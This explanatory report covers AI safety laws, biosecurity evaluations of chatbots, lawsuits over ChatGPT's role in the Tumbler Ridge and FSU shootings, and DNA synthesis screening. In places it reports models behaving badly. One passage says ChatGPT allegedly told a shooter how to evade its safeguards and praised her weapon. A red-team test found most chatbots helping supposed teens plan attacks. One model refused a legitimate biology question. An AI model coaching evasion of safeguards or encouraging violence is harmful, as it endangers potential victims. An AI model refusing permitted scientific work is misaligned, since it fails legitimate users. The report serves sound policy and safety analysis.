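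The worry about conflicting rules also applies less to these laws than to state AI regulation in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template, so a company that complies with the strictest already meets most of the requirements of the other two. California and New York may also let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois would accept a federal system in place of its whole law, but only if that system also requires independent audits.

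Those provisions wouldn't protect the state laws from a weaker federal statute that expressly overrode them, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress hadn't passed such a statute when Pritzker signed SB 315 and was still considering AI bills in late 2026.

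## Company warnings and laboratory evidence, 2025 and 2026

California's SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. When Newsom signed it in September 2025, the leading developers had already announced that some of their models might have reached their own biology thresholds. They made these announcements soon after models began to outscore virologists on a new set of test questions.

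### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT and a Brazilian university. The team wanted questions about failed experiments that a quick search could not answer. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. METR says o3 outscored 94% of the experts.

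The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and credit requires picking out all the correct ones. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is $q^5$, which is about 24% if $q$ is 75% and about 44% if $q$ is 85%. On these assumptions, o3 could nearly double the experts' score by judging each statement correctly 85% of the time instead of 75%, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the published scores suggest.

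The test also covers only part of what an attacker would need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material and measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The report uses only the 107 questions without images from a 279-question version, so its result isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

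SecureBio and its partners sent their results to the main AI companies months before publishing them. xAI responded with a plan that promised virology safeguards for future versions of its model Grok. OpenAI told TIME that it had added protections against biological risks to the models it had released the week before. Anthropic published its models' scores but proposed no specific measures, and Google declined to comment.

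### What "cannot rule out" commits a company to

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These safeguards included filters on dangerous questions and answers, and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's rules require them for models that could substantially help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but said it could no longer rule this out.

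Anthropic's own trials were one reason for the decision. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, describes a notable uplift in those trials on plans for acquiring a biological weapon.

OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. It treated the system as "High" for biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. Google also strengthened its precautions that year. According to Hindustan Times, the three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

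These announcements reflected the limits of the tests as much as the danger, because companies could no longer cite low scores as reassurance. "Cannot rule out" is therefore not an estimate of probability, and a company could honestly use the phrase whether a model had a 2% or a 90% chance of being over the threshold.

A company that uses the phrase commits to treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold, which means having the stronger safeguards in place before release. It doesn't have to withhold the model, run a trial to settle the question, or compensate anyone if the safeguards fail. In the United States, these commitments were voluntary until SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

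Anthropic has since split its threshold for chemical and biological weapons into CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones. In a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. The split is useful because a novice who copies a known virus needs instruction, whereas a team that designs a new one already has expertise and needs help with research. Studies of novices therefore provide very little evidence about CB-2.

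The companies make these judgements themselves. They consult outside experts, who can object to a release but have no power to stop it. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on some of these experts, who said that several chatbots had given them detailed and dangerous answers. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, thought the safeguards a company added after his testing were insufficient.

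Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. That claim is hard to reconcile with their formal position that they can't rule out such help, unless they meant only the answers the experts had collected.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The institute can publish such findings, but the companies decide how to respond. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to help prevent AI-assisted weapons, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab also evaluates those companies' models, it will need strong protection for its independence, because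 they may provide up to two-thirds of its funding.

Stronger safeguards also make models less useful to ordinary scientists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports how several models responded in September 2026 to a question about a method for preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open models answered. A molecular biologist scored the two best open models at 85% and Opus 5 at 75%. One question and one judge are too few to rank the models, but the refusal shows that safeguards each company adopts on its own can block a legitimate user of one model without stopping a malicious user from switching to another.

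### Novices at a computer

Two studies from February 2026 compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, and got very different results. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 participants tasks on computers. Ten people without scientific training answered test questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with or without models.

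| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed this comparison. The experts did better on the fourth, a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

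Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall result as novices with models being "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, repeats this. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If novices without models are right 5% of the time, their odds are $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, which correspond to a success rate of

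$$\frac{0.219}{1 + 0.219} \approx 18\%$$

This roughly matches the reported rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large effect. If the novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to about 81%, or 1.6 times as high.

The results on the question tests depend mainly on the ten people without scientific training. Each of them worked both with and without models, so differences in ability between them mostly cancel out. But ten people can hardly represent novices in general, and some participants had tested language models before.

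The models gave no clear benefit on Long-Form Virology. Everyone who attempted it received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task mainly about reading the right literature rather than finding it. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding and selecting information. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

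Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that only Long-Form Virology was likely to trigger the safeguards. If so, most participants had no trouble with safeguards because they asked nothing the safeguards would block. Long-Form Virology was also the task on which models didn't help. The study is good evidence that models give novices knowledge, but its evidence that safeguards fail is rather weak.

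### Novices in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran the 153-person laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so safeguards interfered much less than in RAND's 2024 exercise.

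Active Site set five tasks:

1. measuring out small volumes of liquid
2. growing human cells
3. assembling DNA
4. producing a harmless virus that researchers use as a tool
5. measuring RNA

Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard. The second, third and fourth tasks formed the core sequence.

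The trial's main result depended on the nine people who completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. One more success with models and one fewer without would have put the group with models ahead, 6.5% to 5.3%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

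The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed them. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference was just short of statistically significant, even when tested only for an improvement. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. No other task showed a significant difference in success.

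After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people complete a task with the internet alone, that means about 28% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This analysis makes better use of the data than the count of nine people, but it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

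The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The steps weren't independent, because someone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so a small early lead could carry through to the end. Such a lead would therefore arise by chance more often than the roughly 1 time in 180,000 expected if the steps were independent and the groups equally good. A better analysis treated each person's progress as a single result and gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that models helped, depending on the task.

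Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without grew more convinced that models would have helped.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large AI companies, helped pay for the trial. The Forum had one representative on an advisory board that was consulted about the design and approved publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance.

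### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so progress in AI doesn't explain the difference.

One likely reason is that the expert who wrote a test question has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out what doesn't matter. In a laboratory, a novice has to do all of that before asking the model anything, and then has to carry out the answer by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some of these skills better from a demonstration than from text, which would fit the preference for YouTube.

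The studies also define success differently. A question test gives credit for each correct answer, whereas the core sequence counted only people who completed three difficult tasks. Someone who got much further with a model but failed at the last step counted the same as someone who never started.

Both results can therefore be right. Models may have provided a useful benefit in the laboratory trial, but its combined estimate suggests that a gain as large as the three-and-a-half-fold one on computers is unlikely. The benefit seems to shrink when people have to do physical work, although the tasks were too different to tell by how much.

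People with some training might gain more from AI models than novices do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and recognise poor answers. The laboratory trial found no sign that models gave more help to participants with more biology experience, but it could check this only for growing cells, and all the participants were close to novices. A trial that included trained biologists would be a better test, and such people may also be a more realistic danger than novices.

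### The transcripts and the 2026 models

The participants' conversations with the models may also explain the disappointing result. Rodriguez and colleagues, working for SecureBio and RAND, found that the mid-2025 models recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them, whereas a 2026 model got both right. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in the DNA task, where participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were about equally likely to request the correct ones.

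But 71 of the 76 people without models also failed, so bad advice from models can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps both groups lacked knowledge that a better model would supply, or perhaps most people would have failed anyway at the next difficult step.

SecureBio also has a position in this dispute. It developed the virology test, took part in the computer study and considers inexperience a weak barrier, a view Jia and colleagues argue on its behalf. Its reading of the transcripts may still be right, but a reading by researchers who expected the opposite would be useful.

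By late 2026, no one appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models, and the newer evidence again comes from question tests. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models do about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test as teams of top virologists.

Models do less well on tasks that require them to adapt to circumstances. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) presents 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments. A model has to make the change and work out how it affects later steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The scores suggest that a novice who relied on a 2026 model would still get incomplete advice quite often, but they don't measure dangerous ability directly because these were ordinary laboratory protocols.

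In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may hide the ambiguity of everyday results. Better tests of this kind should narrow the gap between question-based tests and laboratory work, but they still do not include novices.

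### The experts' forecasts

None of these studies estimates the chance of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

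In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% on the assumption that models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Multiplying each probability by the smallest death toll that counts gives the minimum expected deaths per year:

$$0.003 \times 100{,}000 = 300 \qquad\qquad 0.015 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}500$$

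Under these forecasts, the new abilities would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. This is an average, and almost all years would have no such epidemic. The figure is a minimum because an epidemic could kill far more people than it assumes. If an epidemic killed 10 million people, the expected deaths would be 30,000 a year at the lower rate and 150,000 at the higher one. Over ten years at a constant risk, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

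The probabilities are opinions, because there have been too few comparable epidemics to calculate a rate. Forecasters won't be able to correct them from experience soon, either. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% under the first forecast and 98.5% under the second, so a year without one would barely help anyone choose between them.

The latest models seem to have met the condition about the virology team. This doesn't automatically raise the risk to 1.5%, because the experts based that figure on several assumed abilities. The institute also surveyed 77 people in connection with Active Site's trial, and their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

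The second survey also tested how well its respondents could predict something measurable. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare their forecasts of the trial with its results:

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
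| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. With only 17 virologists, the difference could also be chance. Either way, the errors are a reason for caution about the same people's estimates of an epidemic, which is much harder to predict.

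After learning the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This shift was much smaller than the disagreement among respondents, which the median does not show. In the first round, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

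Parry and colleagues also asked respondents about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of the epidemic risk would rise to 0.7%, so respondents thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. This makes sense because an attacker would still need materials and a motive, and the question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, which help for novices does little to affect. But respondents didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for a 2026 repeat was that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence, rising to 11% by 2030.

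## Chatbots in the planning of shootings and bombings, 2025 and 2026

By the time forecasters in 2026 were estimating the chance of an epidemic, attackers had already used chatbots before two bombings and a school shooting. These cases shifted part of the argument from what information a model can provide to what a company does when a user talks about killing.

### Four attacks

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Six days later, Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT in his preparations, and the sheriff knew of no earlier American case of someone using it to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him public information and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

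A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, according to WTXL's *FSU shooting victim files lawsuit against university's board of trustees*. Florida's attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility, because the accused man allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. No jury has heard that evidence. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* gives a trial date of 8 June 2027. The defence has asked for everything the state has learned about ChatGPT's role, including material that might affect the sentence, so it may intend to argue that the chatbot is partly to blame.

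A month after that shooting, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives, but didn't name the program.

The deadliest of the four attacks was in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* counts 27 injured. Even if all 27 injuries were serious, the victims killed or seriously injured would total 35. The American state laws set a threshold of more than 50, and probably don't cover such shootings anyway.

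### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

Eight months before Van Rootselaar attacked the school, OpenAI closed her account for breaking its rules on violent content but didn't tell the police. Its automated systems had flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. After the closure, she opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

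The public learned of this soon after the attack, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated internally whether to warn the police. In April, Sam Altman apologised in a public letter to the town for not warning the police. OpenAI has since argued in court that it had no duty to warn anyone.

The families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. They claimed the company had been negligent, sold a defective product and aided and abetted the shooting. Another 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked out of mediation. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes him calling this inexcusable and disgraceful.

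The province filed its own suit on 21 September. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the province wants compensation for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and a court order changing how OpenAI detects and handles threats of violence. The local school district sued too, and by November OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting.

| Claim | Status |
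|---|---|
| OpenAI closed the first account in June 2025 and didn't tell the police | Admitted |
| Van Rootselaar returned with a second account | Admitted, but OpenAI says it didn't know at the time |
| Staff found a credible threat and recommended telling Canadian police | Alleged; OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold |
| Public-relations executives overruled the staff | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
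| ChatGPT helped and encouraged her | Alleged; OpenAI disputes that it is liable |
| A warning would have prevented the attack | Alleged by British Columbia; unproven |

The September suits allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, or someone under him decided not to warn police, and that Altman approved the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. One of the complaints makes its accusation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the client believes but does not know directly. The claim is therefore weaker than the claim that staff recommended a warning, which is also supported by what insiders told the Wall Street Journal. Kwon did refer to an "original referral decision", so OpenAI evidently considered telling the police and decided against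 it.

### Help and encouragement

Coverage of these attacks often fails to distinguish whether the chatbot gave the attacker help that was unavailable elsewhere, whether it encouraged the attacker, and whether the company should have warned someone. A company could be at fault on one of these counts but not the others.

There is little public evidence that any of the four attackers needed a chatbot's help. The Las Vegas bomber had military training, and OpenAI says the information he got was public. Investigators in the Palm Springs case described what the bomber asked about, but he may have been able to learn it from a website. The Tumbler Ridge shooter already had guns. No one can tell from chat logs alone how the attackers would have done without a chatbot.

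Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge families, rejects the comparison with a search engine. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" he said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). He believes the chatbot was helping to plan murders. He is right that a chatbot can fit its answers to one person's plan, which a list of links can't do. But he would still have to show that this made a difference to someone who had guns and intended to use them.

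The allegations of encouragement are more serious. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) cites a September article in the magazine Mother Jones reporting that ChatGPT vividly described violence in a classroom and told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards. The magazine article didn't describe its sources. In November the magazine reported that the chatbot had also praised a gun-related device she had made and given her advice about it. The defence that information is public wouldn't address the alleged praise, which a search engine doesn't give.

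In response, OpenAI's lawyers say she sent an average of about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 but only about three a day from November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They also say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district count over 29,000 messages in the full history, perhaps because they include ChatGPT's replies.

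The fall in use is evidence against the idea that the chatbot drew her in more and more deeply until the day of the attack, but it doesn't rule out that the earlier conversations encouraged her. The messages never named the school, which is more relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack than to how ChatGPT responded to her.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the ChatGPT conversations secret and ordered the parties to file largely unredacted complaints by 8 December. She allowed them to redact instructions on making weapons and a name. OpenAI had argued that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation, but Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that no Canadian authority had formally asked her for secrecy. Corley said a central issue in the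 cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

OpenAI's legal arguments, if courts accept them, would defeat many of the claims regardless of what the logs contain. The company argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. A partial precedent against it is a 1997 case in which a US appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers despite the First Amendment. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has not.

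OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone who sues a service provider for negligence has to prove that the provider was careless.

### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

People in the United States generally have no legal duty to prevent a stranger's crime, even when they could do so easily. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976, ruling that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge attack, invoked this duty in October. OpenAI answered in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

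That is true, but the exception was made because a therapist may be the only person who knows about a threat, and OpenAI may have been in that position. However, a therapist has examined the patient and has only a few dozen others, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and nobody at OpenAI reads most of what they write. The comparison fits best after human reviewers have read an account's conversations and recognised a danger, which the plaintiffs say happened in June 2025.

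Even then, the therapists' duty usually applies only if the therapist could identify a victim. Global News repeats Mother Jones's report that the first account's user had discussed an attack on a well-known shopping mall. Police warned about a mall attack would have known whom to visit, but not that the school needed protection.

OpenAI's rule is to notify the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so reviewers could have been right that the threat was credible while their managers were right that it wasn't imminent. If so, the fault lay mostly in the rule. The rule works when someone announces an attack for the next day, but people often spend months preparing to kill, and a warning is probably most useful while there is still time to investigate.

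OpenAI has argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman in the Florida State University (FSU) shooting planned. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes a survivor's federal suit against the company and more than a dozen affiliates. In its reply to one woman's suit, OpenAI also said it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. After families and survivors amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them.

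Outside court, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool and said that it is "not responsible for this terrible crime". The company will find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have known in the Tumbler Ridge case, because it had closed the attacker's account over violent content.

The Tumbler Ridge cases may never reach these questions in California, because OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear them. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI argues that the victims, police, mental-health providers and school officials are there, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena. OpenAI might also use their role to contest causation, since a jury could conclude that several Canadian institutions had chances to prevent the attack.

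The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Both sides have a point about the evidence, and both probably also have a financial motive, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. Corley set a hearing for 17 December on whether the suit should stay in the United States.

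### The privacy objection to wider reporting

If courts or legislators required companies to report more users, most of the people reported would probably be harmless. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they will never act on, and some use them to write crime fiction. People in distress might stop looking for help if they expected the police to read their messages, and a police visit can go badly for someone in a crisis. Kwon says his teams try to identify signs of violence while protecting users' privacy.

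An invented example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users plan an attack in a given year. An automated system flags 45 of them, and also wrongly flags 1 in every 100,000 of the other users, which is about 5,000 people. The share of flagged users who are really planning an attack is

$$\frac{45}{45 + 5{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

If the company sent every flag to the police, more than 99% of the reports would be false alarms. If trained reviewers read the flagged conversations first, discarded 99% of the false alarms and kept 40 of the 45 real cases, the police would receive about 90 reports, of which 44% would be real.

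Real reviewers are unlikely to be that accurate, because a detailed fantasy and a detailed plan can look the same. But the example suggests that the privacy objection is much stronger against automatic reporting than against reports that reviewers have checked. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's reviewers had checked Van Rootselaar's conversations and wanted to report them. A duty to report only such cases would expose far fewer people. However, a company could avoid that duty by employing fewer reviewers, unless the law also required it to review conversations.

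Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that only the people who make money from these safety systems examine them. Outside auditors could at least check how often reviewers recommend a report and how often managers refuse.

### Testing how chatbots respond to violent requests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN ran the best-known systematic test in late 2025. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on 10 popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the scenarios reflected real types of attack in the United States and Europe, such as school shootings and stabbings, and that the supposed users signalled an interest in violence.

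Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the 10 chatbots were willing to help. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. Neither refused every time, so even these two fell short of what a worried parent would want.

Google and OpenAI told CNN that they had since introduced newer models, and Meta said it had fixed the problem. These answers are hard to assess without repeating the test.

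The test is evidence on whether chatbots detect a user's apparent purpose and respond to it. It doesn't measure uplift, because it had no comparison with a search engine. The researchers chose the conversations and made the warning signs fairly visible, so the failures are more troubling, but the results don't estimate how often real teenagers get such help. Claude's results suggest that it was technically possible for the other chatbots to refuse more often. The scenarios contained only supposed attackers, so the test doesn't show how often a chatbot that refused more would also turn away novelists, historians and worried relatives.

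### What governments did

After the Wall Street Journal's report, Canadian officials pressed OpenAI to change how it handles threats, and the company agreed to new policies for working with Canadian police. It said it would improve its referrals to police and its detection of banned users who return, the two areas where its failures matter most in this case. British Columbia alleges in its suit that Altman promised reforms and the company never followed through. OpenAI told Global News in April that it had already strengthened its safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check either statement, and police can't enforce voluntary policies.

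In September the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over its records of the conversations, as part of an investigation into how ChatGPT used personal data to produce its answers. British Columbia had also been asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code to deal with AI, and was still asking in November, just after voters replaced the provincial government that had brought the lawsuit. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing for the Criminal Code changes.

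Florida has gone furthest in court. It opened its criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and later widened it to include the killings of two University of South Florida students, after prosecutors alleged that the suspect had used ChatGPT. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning of the dangers.

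The attorney general, James Uthmeier, then asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and to bar minors from using ChatGPT. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes his argument that Altman had himself called for the industry to slow down. The restriction on minors clearly relates to the harms in Florida's suit. The university shooting is harder to use as a justification for halting training, because the accused man allegedly used a model that was already on the market and would remain available to adults under the order.

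## Government measures against AI-assisted biological weapons, 2025 and 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026, governments' efforts against AI-assisted biological weapons focused on companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA. Someone who has learned from a chatbot how to make a virus may still need to buy genetic material, which a seller can refuse to supply.

### How synthesis screening works

A laboratory usually orders DNA online by sending a company the sequence it wants as text. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* likens the company's screening of the order to a security check. The company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before filling, delaying or rejecting the order. The customer check is necessary because the sequence alone often can't show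 whether an order is suspicious, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. The company can also keep a record, which lets investigators trace a dangerous sequence back to its buyer.

Gene synthesis screening is much older than ChatGPT. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists showed they could make poliovirus synthetically. In 2009, DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop voluntary safeguards. The US health department issued guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

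Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the result "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Gammack points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips screening may win the order.

A voluntary system is weak because an attacker can choose a company that doesn't screen. Suppose nine of ten companies screen, and each of the nine stops 95% of dangerous orders. An attacker who chose a company at random would fail about 86% of the time, but one who knew which company didn't screen would face no check, however good the other nine companies' software was.

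The screening software needs to improve. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that some AI-designed sequences could pass the screening then in use, and they worked with screening providers on a fix that caught most of these sequences.

Synthesis screening is useful with or without AI, so people who disagree about regulating AI models can still agree on it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes its political momentum to biosecurity incidents, support from the DNA industry and bipartisan concern about national security.

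Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to support a law that would make their rivals pay too, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks. But those rivals save money by skipping this safeguard, so the companies' interest largely matches the public's. Capture would be a more serious concern if the big suppliers wrote the technical standards and made them needlessly expensive for small ones.

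### The order of May 2025 and its missed deadline

In April 2024 the White House published the screening framework that Biden's executive order had called for. It applied only to federally funded research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-emergency agency. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

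The order was mainly about dangerous experiments on pathogens rather than AI. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations, the order also called for a strategy within 180 days on risky research that has no federal funding. That was a sensible addition, because grant conditions don't bind people who don't apply for grants.

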